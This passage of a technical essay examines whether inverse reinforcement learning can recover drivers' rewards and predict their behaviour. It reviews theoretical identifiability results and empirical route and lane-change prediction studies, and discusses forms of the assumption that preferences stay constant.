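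*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she misjudged the work. An observer who attributes her behaviour to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night.

Shah and colleagues try to learn the planner from data. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone doesn't exclude the negative explanation, so they also assume either that the person's planning is close to optimal or that the observer knows her reward in some of the tasks. An experimenter could make the reward known in a driving simulator by paying people for each second they save. The mistakes people made in these tasks would help to interpret their behaviour when their aim was unknown.

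Shah and colleagues ran their tests on simulated agents on a grid, some overconfident, some short-sighted and some easily tempted by a small reward nearby. They trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned. Learning the planner gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network planned so inexactly that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. Shah and colleagues expected such networks to improve, so the result reflects the limits of the tools available in 2019 more than a flaw in the idea.

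An error can even be informative if the observer knows what kind it is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so the choice doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals it to the observer.

All these replies add an assumption about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unavoidable, and they call such assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. The results below mostly concern what an observer can learn about the reward if the observer has the response rule right.

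### A sequence of tasks

Watching the same person in different tasks can settle questions that longer watching in one task cannot. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward in each task into two parts:

reward in task t = θ + Rₜ

Here θ is specific to the person, unknown, and assumed to be the same in every task, while Rₜ is specific to the task and known. In the paper's example, Rₜ rewards an automated car for completing a parallel park, and θ contains the principles of good driving, such as courtesy. A car given only Rₜ might park successfully but box in the cars next to it.

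In one version of the problem, the software agent that is learning θ chooses the tasks. Amin and colleagues construct an environment in which the person, from each state, can either stay or move to a reference state worth zero. If she stays, θ + Rₜ is at least zero in that state. The agent then changes Rₜ and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. A researcher could use the same method to measure how much a driver minds letting someone in, by offering a bonus of 0.5 for doing it, then 0.75 if she refuses or 0.25 if she accepts. If θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find it to within 0.01. The searches for all the states run at the same time, so the number of demonstrations needed to reach accuracy ε grows only as log(1/ε), however many states there are.

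Nobody chooses the commuter's tasks on a public road. In the other version, tasks arrive in any order, possibly from an opponent who wants the agent to fail. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person accepts it if it comes within ε of the best available. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and she demonstrates what she would have done. Amin and colleagues prove that their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of weights in θ. It works as follows:

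1. Keep an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere in d dimensions) that contains all the weights still considered possible, and act as if the true weights were at its centre, c.
2. When the person objects, compare the feature totals of her choice, x*, with those of the agent's choice, x. Hers is better by more than ε under the true weights, but it is no better under c. Subtracting one inequality from the other removes the task reward and leaves (θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε.
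3. The true weights must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre. Discard the other half and draw the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. The new volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one.
4. No cut ever removes weights within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume can't shrink indefinitely, and the mistakes must come to an end.

The full bound is 2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε). With four weights (d = 4) and ε = 0.1, it allows about 175 mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, because an opponent can keep asking about one weight at a time and choose the value at which the agent is as likely to be wrong as right.

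The bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes but not when it makes them. If the same task keeps returning, the agent can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, but it learns nothing more about θ. The commuter's ramp may remain the same task for months, until a software update turns it into a new one. Amin and colleagues show that θ is known to within ε once no possible task could cause another mistake, but an agent that doesn't choose its tasks can't make sure it reaches that point. Even an agent that can set the task rewards may be unable to determine θ if the environment never changes. If every available manoeuvre has the same total for some feature, the person's choices can't show how much they care about it.

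Amin and colleagues' result also requires a more cooperative and consistent person than the commuter. She doesn't inspect the car's forecasts, although when a forecast is wrong, her actual merge can serve as the demonstration. A single merge is much less informative than a complete policy, and for single-trajectory demonstrations they prove a weaker bound that grows roughly with d²/ε². The proof also assumes that her demonstrations are optimal. If she had a lapse, the agent could discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains her true weights and could not recover it.

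### Two environments and a third

Cao and colleagues allow for noisy choices. They show that two environments can be enough to determine the reward, and the rebuilt junction illustrates how. Write *road* for how much more the driver likes the left road than the right one, and *place* for how much more she likes X than Y. The log-odds that she goes left are

before the rebuilding = road + place

after the rebuilding = road − place

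so *road* is half the sum of the two log-odds, and *place* is half their difference. If she goes left 73% of the time before and 27% after, the log-odds are 1 and −1. Then *road* is 0 and *place* is 1, which means that she cares only about reaching X. If she goes left 73% of the time before and 50% after, each is 0.5.

The general theorem uses the same idea. The policy in each environment determines the reward except for one free value per state. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives n × k equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects a choice. A difference in discount factor alone can be enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can fail. If one shaping of the reward in the first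 environment and another in the second can produce the same function, the observer can't tell which reward is the true one.

A small difference between environments is enough in theory but gives poor estimates. Suppose the new junction is replaced by a diversion that sends one driver in ten from each road to the other destination. The second equation becomes road + 0.8 × place, so *place* is now five times the difference between the two log-odds, and any error in measuring that difference is also multiplied by five. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution.

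An episode with a fixed end provides some variation by itself. The driver chooses partly for the future when ten steps remain and almost entirely for the present when one remains, so comparing these choices helps to separate immediate from later reward. Cao and colleagues, extending a result of Kim and colleagues, prove that this variation can be enough to determine the reward from a single environment. Their conditions include a reward that doesn't change during the episode, enough variety in where actions lead, and a known reward for each final state. The last condition is a problem at the merge, because the observer wants to find out, among other things, how much the commuter values ending up in front.

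*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns Cao and colleagues' condition into a test that a computer can run. The test uses a matrix with 2n columns, built from the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1 (the rank is the number of linearly independent columns). An observer who knows how the environments work can run this test before collecting any behavioural data.

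They also prove that no number of environments is enough to determine the full reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, which is one the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather. The commuter may hate rain, but she can't choose whether it rains, so her behaviour won't reveal the dislike. In this case, not knowing about it doesn't affect forecasts, because a dislike that lowers the reward of all her options equally doesn't change which one she takes.

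Predicting behaviour in a new environment therefore doesn't require full knowledge of the reward. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition, again as a comparison of ranks. If watching the person in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward, then every reward that fits the old environments predicts the right policy in the new one. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent one step in addition to its own move. They observed four simulated experts, each under a different distribution of winds. The recovered reward was wrong, but planning with it under an unseen distribution gave the correct policy. Observing more than four experts did not improve the result.

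A model of company investment gave a similar result. The matrix had rank 552, far below the 799 needed to determine the reward. The data still sufficed to predict investment when random shocks to productivity had a standard deviation of 0.6, although the standard deviations in the two observed environments were only 0.02 and 0.04. When Rolland and colleagues also supplied the three correct features, the data determined the reward exactly.

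These were simulations in which the experts followed the assumed response rule and the researchers could compute their policies. For a real person, the observer has to estimate the policy in each environment from a limited number of choices. The test for transfer also requires the new environment's transition probabilities. A manufacturer could in principle run the test before updating a car's software, but would first have to describe how the new software responds to everything the commuter might do.

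### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Often the observer has a record of behaviour in one environment and needs to forecast behaviour in another before seeing any there. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they handle the fact that more than one reward fits the record. Some take any reward that fits, which works if it happens to be the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards that fit, which can be very cautious and hard to compute. A third group averages over the rewards that fit.

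An average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen any data. They propose limits on the long-run values instead, which give equal weight to all the policies a person might show. The average reward, or centroid, then has a simple formula. For a person who always takes the best action, it is 1 for each action she took and 0 for the alternatives in the same state. For a noisily rational person it is

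r(s, a) = log P(a | s)

Rawat and Rust use this same function as a warning, because it fits any record perfectly but usually differs from the true reward. At the rebuilt junction it still gives the left road a higher reward, by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so it predicts that the driver will go left and end up in Y. Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency in simulations. When they reversed the controls on a grid, so that the action for moving right moved the agent left, the policies from their method largely repeated the recorded actions. If nothing distinguishes liking a road from liking its destination, averaging the possible rewards produces something close to copying past actions. Lazzati and Metelli present the centroid as a way to decide when no other information is available, and do not claim that it is what the person wants.

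Some forecasts are the same under every reward that fits the past behaviour, so there is no need to choose between those rewards. Rawat and Rust report results of this kind by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026). A simple case is a known payment added to an otherwise unchanged environment. Suppose the left road at the old junction gets a toll that lowers the driver's reward by 0.5. Whether she likes the road or likes X, the advantage of going left falls from 1 to 0.5, and the forecast is that she goes left 62% of the time. The shaping terms still cancel because each road leads where it did before.

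A fine for cutting in at the merge would be a change of this kind if the observer knew how much the money mattered to the commuter. Software that made the automated car drive more assertively would not count, because it changes what happens after she decides to pass.

### Why the episodes must share a reward

Rolland and colleagues suggest that their theorems would also apply to one person in a changing environment, provided her reward stays fixed and she adapts to each change. This is the commuter's situation. But the changes that best distinguish one possible reward from another, such as a new junction, a winter or a software update, may be months apart, and her preferences can change in the meantime.

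Suppose the driver at the fork at first cares only about reaching X, so she goes left 73% of the time. While the engineers are at work, her child starts school in Y, and reaching Y becomes worth 1 more to her than reaching X. The left road now leads to Y, so she still goes left 73% of the time. The observer finds log-odds of 1 in both periods, calculates that *road* is 1 and *place* is 0, and wrongly concludes that she likes the left road. If the reward can differ between the two periods, there are four unknowns and only two equations, so her choices at the two junctions no longer determine *road* and *place*.

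If the engineers then restored the old junction, the observer would predict that she goes left 73% of the time, but she would go left only 27% of the time. The observer could tell from the failed forecast that some assumption was wrong, but not which one. Her preferences might have changed, or she might have wanted to reach X all along and been slow to notice both the rebuilding and the restoration.

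## How accurate the predictions are on recorded driving

If a forecast of the commuter's next merge is wrong, any of the four premises could be false. In tests on recorded driving, researchers usually fit a reward function to part of a drive and then predict another part, or even the same part, so the driver's preferences have little time to change. The result is therefore mainly a test of premise 1, that the driver was noisily rational for some reward function.

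Taken literally, premise 1 is too weak to test, because every record of behaviour fits some reward function. Researchers can only test the more specific claim that a particular list of features, combined with a particular response rule, reproduces what drivers do. The accuracy of these predictions depends a great deal on what researchers count as correct.

### Routes

The Pittsburgh taxi study tested its model on trips left out of the fitting. Given a trip's start and destination, the model picked its most probable route, which matched the driver's route for 78.8% of the distance on average. Other writers often cite this as predicting routes with nearly 80% accuracy, but it is a share of distance, not of trips. The match reached 90% of the distance on only 53% of trips. A model in which every driver takes the fastest route scored 72% and 43% on the same two measures. Most of the 78.8% therefore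 reflects that taxi drivers tend to take fast routes. The fitted weights added about six percentage points on the first measure and ten on the second.

Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used over 100,000 miles of taxi driving to predict a driver's next turn, her route to a known destination, and her destination given the route so far. The next turn is a much smaller prediction than a route, and a model can do well at it without a reward function. Krumm (2008), in *A Markov Model for Driver Turn Prediction*, predicted a driver's next road segment with 90% accuracy using only the segments she had just driven and her long-term GPS history. The segments averaged 237.5 metres, so ten of them cover about 2.4 kilometres. If each prediction had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the model would get ten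 in a row right only 35% of the time.

Krumm's model is a copied policy that predicts a driver's behaviour from her own past trips. It is a strong baseline on roads she already knows. A reward function is worth estimating only if it predicts her driving better than her habits do, or if it can predict her driving on roads where she has no habits.

The largest application of IRL to routes is in Google Maps. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved "global route quality" by 16–24%. Quality means the share of trips on which the traveller's route exactly matched the suggested one. The improvement is relative, so a rise from 50% to 60% would count as 20%.

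The measure is demanding and the test is very large, so the result is good evidence that a learned reward captures something about how people choose routes. It is weaker evidence that the reward compactly summarises what they want, because the Google function has about three parameters for every trip in the data, whereas the Pittsburgh reward described a route by 22 counts. The Google function also pools travellers, so the improvement is in predicting what people tend to prefer on a given road, not what any one of them will do on a future trip.

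### Trajectories and decisions on the motorway

A merge takes seconds, and the car needs to predict positions and speeds as well as choices. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) asked whether a driver's own reward function predicts her behaviour better than one fitted to drivers in general. They used 15 minutes of morning traffic on 640 metres of US Highway 101, taken from NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle tracks. They selected 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes.

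Z is difficult to compute for continuous driving, so Huang and colleagues reduced the driver's options to about 30 candidate trajectories. Each candidate combines a target speed with staying in lane or moving left or right, and the maximum-entropy formula gives its probability. They measured the error as the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the closest of the model's three most probable candidates.

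| Model | Average error after five seconds |
|---|---|
| Personal reward function | 2.07 m |
| General reward function | 2.68 m |
| Rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The personal rewards reduced prediction error by 23% compared with the general one. The learned rewards outperformed the two simpler models by a larger margin, but those models made only one prediction each, while the reward models made three. Allowing three predictions can also hide a wrong decision, because one may stay in lane while another changes lanes.

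The advantage of personal rewards may be overstated, because Huang and colleagues fitted each one to much of the driving on which they tested it. They took 50 five-second clips from each vehicle's track, which lasted 50 to 70 seconds, then chose 35 at random for fitting and kept 15 for testing. Fifty such clips add up to 250 seconds, so they must overlap. If the clips start at even intervals, neighbouring clips share about four of their five seconds, and more than nine in ten test clips have at least one neighbour among the clips used for fitting. Huang and colleagues fitted the general reward to 150 clips from 20 vehicles, so for most drivers the test clips did not overlap with the clips used to fit it.

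The personal rewards also benefited from good information about the surrounding cars, which followed their recorded paths unless the driver's candidate trajectory forced them to brake. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded paths with forecasts, which a real car would have to rely on, the personal error rose to 2.32 metres and the general error to 2.72 metres, reducing the difference to 15%.

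*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) keeps the features fixed and compares response rules, whereas Huang and colleagues compared reward functions. In its model, drivers differ in how many steps they reason about each other. A level-0 driver treats the other car as stationary, a level-1 driver responds to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on. The method estimates the drivers' levels along with their rewards. Tian and colleagues fitted it to 30 forced merges from INTERACTION, another collection of real traffic, and tested it on 15 more. They compared it with a rule that puts everyone at level 1 and one that assigns a leader and a follower in advance.

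| Response rule | Correct decisions to yield or not | Average distance from the real trajectory (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred from the data | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone at level 1 | 73% | 17.38 |
| Fixed leader and follower | 60% | 24.02 |

The rules rank in the same order on both measures, but the test is small. If each merge counts once, the 20-point gap between the top two rules is a difference of three merges.

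The rules also led to different estimates of what the same drivers wanted. When levels were inferred, the driver already in the lane put most weight on progress and comfort, which is plausible for someone with right of way. When Tian and colleagues put everyone at level 1, the weights for both drivers shifted towards safety and comfort. With a fixed leader and follower, the weights for the driver in the lane fell into two clusters depending on where the search started, one with more weight on safety and the other with more on progress. Assuming the wrong response rule can therefore distort the estimated reward in real data, as it did in the commuter calculation.

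Uncommon decisions are the hardest to predict. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, tried to predict aggressive cut-ins in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. In each sample, a driver is alongside a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds in the next lane, and the model predicts whether she will shortly move into it. Drivers did so in 21.5% of samples. Song fitted four versions of the reward function and tested them on the 30% of samples held out from the fitting. In the table, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted.

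| Reward function | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present situation only | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| With finer categories and interaction terms | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| With recent history as well | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| With short simulations of the traffic | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

Always predicting "stay" would be right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of these models. Song acknowledges this and points out that this strategy would never predict a cut-in. But the version with the best precision missed three in four cut-ins, and the version with the best recall missed half, and more than half of its cut-in predictions were wrong. Song gave cut-ins extra weight in the fitting to make the models more sensitive to them, so the predicted probabilities of a cut-in tend to be higher than the real frequencies. A planner that weighs outcomes by their probabilities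 would have to correct for that.

Song attributes an earlier model's poor precision of 4.4% to its hand-specified utility function, but the published figures for that model are inconsistent. If it correctly identified 39% of cut-ins and 74.3% of "stay" cases, and 21.5% of cases were cut-ins, its precision would be about 29%. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that learning the reward improves the predictions.

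Song's predictions also use less game theory than the paper's title suggests. In the three more accurate versions, the reward for cutting in is the same whether or not the other driver yields, so the forecast depends only on the features of the situation, weighted and passed through the exponential formula. This has the form of a logistic regression, which an engineer could equally describe as a way of copying the policy.

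A learned reward can also choose a car's own trajectory. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a planner of this kind from Motional, a company that develops automated cars. The planner proposes a variety of trajectories, removes the unsafe ones with a separate filter and scores the rest with a model fitted by the maximum-entropy method to more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. Using this planner, the company's car drove itself in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. A planner's task is easier than a forecaster's in one respect, because it can choose any acceptable trajectory and doesn't have to identify the one that a particular person will take.

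### The Sadigh model and 5,581 lane changes

The original evidence for the driver model in Sadigh's planner came from eight people in a simulator. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) report in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that this evaluation relied mostly on looking at averaged trajectories. The only systematic analysis concerned coarse outcomes, such as whether the human yielded. When Siebinga and colleagues tested their reconstruction of the model on highD, they knew of no earlier test of such a model on real traffic.

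The dataset contains 60 recordings from six places on German motorways. On average, a recording covers 416 metres of road and a vehicle stays in view for 14.34 seconds. Siebinga and colleagues set aside the three recordings with a merging lane and collected every single change to the left in the other 57, for a total of 5,581. They excluded changes to the right because German drivers have to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model has no feature that represents that rule.

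They then fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change, as if each came from a different person. The fitting failed for 2,302 lane changes, or 41%. For each of the remaining 3,279, they placed a simulated driver with the fitted weights at the start of the scene the weights came from. They supplied the true future movements of the surrounding cars and let the simulated driver continue for as long as the original recording. All the human drivers had changed lanes without a collision.

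| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If one counts the failed fits as well, the method reproduced 24% of the original 5,581 lane changes.

The simulated drivers that did change lanes also left less room than people do. When they crossed into the new lane, they were on average 0.85 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 1.05 seconds for the humans. They were also closing on it faster. Siebinga and colleagues measured this by the inverse of the time to collision, which averaged 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for the humans, corresponding to collision times of about two and five seconds. Simulated drivers that stayed in lane mostly tailgated the vehicle ahead, whereas people let the gap vary around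 a distance they like.

These errors could mislead an automated car's planner. If it predicts that a driver will stay in her lane, the car may accelerate into the space she is about to enter. If it predicts that she will accept tiny gaps, the car may brake for cut-ins she would never attempt.

Siebinga and colleagues describe their test as a best case for the model. It is also a best case for the argument for prediction, since the model is fitted and tested on the same driver, road and few seconds. Neither a change in the driver's preferences nor a new environment can therefore explain the failure. The natural conclusion is that these features and this response rule do not describe how the drivers behaved.

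The test was harsh in another way, though, because small errors could accumulate. The method fits weights to pieces of driving 0.2 seconds long, but the simulated driver then had to continue for many times that length. An automated car on the road would measure the real driver's position again at every step and could correct its prediction. The 40% is therefore closer to an estimate of how often the model would predict a lane change from the driver's first appearance in the recording, and it does not measure how often the planner's prediction for the next moment is right.

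### Horizon, features and weights

The failures might come from choices in the reconstruction about how far ahead the simulated driver plans, which features the reward function includes, and what values the weights may take.

Siebinga and colleagues had the simulated driver plan five steps ahead, as in the original work, but made each step one frame of the recordings, which have 25 frames per second. The plan therefore covers only 0.2 seconds, during which a car at the average speed of 29.7 metres per second travels about six metres. They also limited the car's sideways acceleration to 1.63 metres per second squared, the highest value in the dataset, so a car that starts out driving straight can move only about three centimetres sideways before the plan ends. The simulated driver will begin a lane change only if it is worthwhile within those three centimetres.

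People often change lanes because of something much further ahead. Siebinga and colleagues give the example of a driver who moves into a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a lorry some way down the road. For several seconds she is worse off on every feature in the model. No choice of weights would lead a simulated driver that looks only 0.2 seconds ahead to make this move, so the short horizon probably explains why many of the simulated drivers stayed in lane.

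Short-sighted planning is a less convincing explanation for the collisions. The collision feature spreads over many metres along the road, so the penalty begins to rise well before impact. Even a very short-sighted simulated driver would brake if the feature's weight were high enough. Siebinga and colleagues replayed a random selection of the simulations and found that the weight was too low for many of the drivers that collided.

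This happens because the collision feature depends only on the distance between two cars, so a car ten metres away counts the same whether it is approaching fast or pulling away. A person who changes lanes near another vehicle at a similar speed may be quite safe, but she enters an area where the feature is high. The fitting procedure can fit this behaviour only by giving collisions a low weight. The simulated driver still stays in its lane, because moving towards the other vehicle would lower its reward. When it reaches the slower vehicle ahead, the low weight is not enough to make it brake.

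In these cases, fitting the weights made the model worse. Siebinga and colleagues would expect a modelled driver with the same faulty feature but sensible, hand-picked weights to change lanes at the wrong moment, whereas the one with fitted weights crashes. They recommend features based on time to collision and expect similar problems in other models with distance-based collision features.

The speed feature caused a different problem. Siebinga and colleagues did not know each driver's preferred speed, so they used the highest speed she reached in the recording. A driver who slows down for traffic then moves steadily away from her supposed preference. Because the weights could be positive or negative, the fitting procedure may give this deviation a positive weight, as if she liked it. A positive weight can make the logarithm in the Levine-Koltun formula undefined. The initial slope pushed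 the speed weight strongly in the positive direction in 97% of the failed fits and in none of a random sample of 100 successful fits.

Restricting the signs of the weights might fix some of the 2,302 failed fits, as Siebinga and colleagues suggest. But if a positive weight fits a driver's record best, the best permitted value will often be close to zero, which describes someone who doesn't care how fast she goes. The restriction would also do little to prevent most of the collisions, because a collision weight can have the right sign and still be too small.

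Another possible cause is that, as in Sadigh's model, the driver's choices are treated as noisy in learning but exact in prediction. The simulated driver therefore follows the learned weights more consistently than the human did.

Siebinga and colleagues did not vary the horizon, the features and the restrictions separately, so their results don't show how much of the failure each one explains. The study by Huang and colleagues suggests that such choices matter a great deal. It used candidate trajectories that extend five seconds ahead, measured risk by the time between vehicles, and fixed the weight on collisions at a large negative value. Its errors were about two metres, although on a different road and by a less strict measure. The highD test is strong evidence against one version of the driver model and against trusting any version without a similar test, but it doesn't show that every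 reward function would fail.

### Neural trajectory predictors

Most current work on predicting traffic uses neural trajectory predictors, which don't estimate a driver's reward. A predictor takes the last few seconds of everyone's movement, usually with a map, and computes a probability distribution over their movement in the next few seconds. Researchers train it on large collections of recordings to make the movements that followed as probable as possible. It is closer to a copied policy than to an inferred reward, although it predicts a path rather than a single action.

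*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from models based on physics and planning to learned ones, with rapid gains on standard benchmarks. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned methods are now common in traffic simulation and increasingly common in automated cars on public roads. These methods include imitation learning, reinforcement learning and world models (learned simulators of how a whole scene develops).

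None of the motorway studies above compared its reward functions with a modern neural predictor. Tian and colleagues used two other forms of IRL for comparison, and Song used an earlier game-theoretic model. Huang and colleagues used a constant-velocity model and two sets of hand-written rules, the Intelligent Driver Model for following and MOBIL for changing lanes. According to Rahmani and colleagues, these rules reproduce some overall traffic patterns but capture differences between individuals poorly, so beating them at predicting individual drivers is a modest achievement. Huang and colleagues say that neural networks perform strongly, but they chose a linear reward because its weights are easier to interpret and, they believed, would generalise better.

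Generalisation is the weak point of the neural predictors. Wang and colleagues write that even the best often lose much of their accuracy outside the kind of data they were trained on, for example on unfamiliar road layouts or where driving customs differ. A reward function should have an advantage in those conditions, but the motorway studies don't test whether it does. Huang and colleagues fitted and tested on the same stretch of road, Tian and colleagues on the same merge, and Siebinga and colleagues on the same seconds of driving. The route studies come closer to such a test, because they apply one set of weights to trips between different places.

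Neural predictors have the better record on familiar data. A fair comparison would fit both neural and reward-based models to the same recordings and then test them on a different road. Until someone does this, the advantage of reward-based models on unfamiliar data remains mostly theoretical. The two approaches can also be combined, since a neural network can compute the reward.

Wang and colleagues also criticise benchmarks for typically comparing a prediction with a recording in which nobody acted on the prediction. This criticism applies to the IRL studies too. In a real merge, the automated car acts on its prediction and the commuter reacts. A model that is very accurate on recordings may still be wrong about how she would respond to something the car has never done in front of her.

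### What a few seconds of driving leave untested

The commuter's car needs to predict the same person on another day. The studies differ in how close they come to that.

| Study | How long the data follow a driver | What the researchers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh taxis | Up to twelve weeks | Other trips, with one reward for all drivers |
| Huang and colleagues | 50 to 70 seconds | Other clips of the same drive |
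| Tian and colleagues | One merge | Other merges |
| Song | One pass along a filmed stretch | Held-out samples of traffic |
| Siebinga and colleagues | 14 seconds on average | The lane change used for the fitting |

The data come from drone video, in which a driver who uses the same stretch of motorway again the next morning appears as a new vehicle. Siebinga and colleagues therefore had to treat every lane change as if a different person had made it.

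An important advantage of drone recordings is that the drivers are unaware of them. Siebinga and colleagues prefer such data because people may drive differently when they know that researchers are watching. Following a driver for weeks usually requires equipment in her car or on her phone, so she probably knows she is being recorded. Researchers therefore tend to get either a few seconds of natural behaviour or a longer record of behaviour that the recording may have influenced.

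A short record also makes it hard to separate a driver's traits from her circumstances. Suppose Huang and colleagues' method gives a woman on Highway 101 a low weight on speed. She may be patient, or she may be about to leave at the next exit. For the rest of that minute, both explanations give the same prediction, because she has not yet reached the exit. Huang and colleagues could therefore find that personal rewards predict better than a general one even if none of the differences between drivers lasted until the next day. They assume that the weights stay constant during the drive, and acknowledge that this may not hold in real traffic.

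The drone and roadside recordings don't show how experience changes an encounter either, because they capture two drivers meeting once, for a few seconds, and don't link that meeting to any other. The commuter has met the automated car many times and may have learned that it brakes early.

To test the forecast for her next merge, researchers would need to record her merges on successive mornings, fit a reward function to the earlier ones and predict the later ones in order. They would also need to make the same predictions from a simple count of how often she had passed, and from a reward function fitted to other drivers. Comparing her reward function's predictions with the first set would show whether it improves on the count on that ramp, and comparing them with the second would show whether her own history adds anything. Some studies have followed the same drivers over several trips, but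 researchers can't make either comparison from the accuracy figures for motorway recordings.

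## What it means for a reward to stay the same

Premise 3, the constancy assumption, must be stated more exactly before anyone can test it on successive mornings. Saying that the commuter's reward function stays "the same" could mean that her weights stay constant, or that they change while whatever determines them stays constant.

### Four forms of the assumption

Write wₙ for the commuter's weights in episode n and cₙ for her circumstances that morning, such as whether she is late.

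| Form | Weights in each episode | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | wₙ = w | The weights |
| Contextual | wₙ = g(cₙ) | The way the weights depend on circumstances |
| Redrawn | wₙ is a fresh draw from a distribution D | The distribution |
| Evolving | wₙ₊₁ depends on wₙ and on what happened in episode n | The rule of change |

In the merge calculation, the commuter passes on a dry morning with probability 0.27 if she values a second at 1 and 0.73 if she values it at 2. The four forms use these numbers differently.

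If her weights are identical every morning, each past merge is equally good evidence about her next merge and about one a year from now. The forecasts for her fourth morning assumed identical weights.

Contextual weights allow her to be patient on some mornings and hurried on others, as long as something measurable accounts for the difference. Suppose a second is worth 1 to her, plus 1 more if she is late. Those two numbers never change, but her chance of passing is 0.27 when she is on time and 0.73 when she is late. The model can also forecast a combination that nobody has observed, such as a late morning in the rain, where the risk of 4 gives a 0.50 chance of passing. Before the merge begins, however, the automated car needs information on whether she is late.

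If the driver's weights are redrawn each morning, the observer can predict how often she passes but not whether she will pass on a given morning. If she is hurried on six mornings in seven, at random, the predicted probability of passing is 0.67 on every dry morning and 0.45 on every wet one. A longer record makes these figures more reliable but does not move them closer to 0 or 1. A constant weight that makes her pass on two dry mornings in three gives almost the same probabilities, 0.67 and 0.42, so counting her passes would hardly distinguish constant weights from redrawn ones.

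With evolving weights, the order of her past choices affects the forecast. Suppose she is equally likely to start out patient or hurried, and has a 90% chance of staying the same from one morning to the next. The probability that she passes on the fourth morning is then 0.53 after pass, pass, yield and 0.60 after yield, pass, pass. With identical weights, both were 0.61. For a morning next month, the probability is close to 0.50 whatever her past choices, because her present state has very little effect by then.

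The same driver can fit several of these descriptions. If lateness determines her weights, an observer who can see her calendar can use a contextual model. To an observer without the calendar, her weights seem to change at random, or to evolve if she tends to be late for several days running.

The noisily rational model can also describe a reward that changes. In the economists' version that Rawat and Rust review, a person always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a "preference shock" that she can see and the observer cannot. If new shocks are drawn from a particular fixed distribution at every decision, the choice probabilities follow the same exponential formula. The usual models also assume that successive shocks are independent. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say it is made to keep computation manageable. It fails when, for example, the shock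 comes from being late, because a driver who is late at the start of a merge is still late three seconds later.

### Where models make the assumption

Much of the work on learning rewards from people assumes identical weights, sometimes by definition. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The game's definition includes "static reward parameters", θ, which are drawn at random together with the starting state and then stay fixed as the state changes at each step.

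In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, and the human makes two paperclips, as someone with θ above one half would if she ignored the robot. The robot's average estimate of θ becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, with an expected reward of 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. If θ had meanwhile fallen to 0.3, the paperclips would be worth only 27, while 90 staples would be worth 63.

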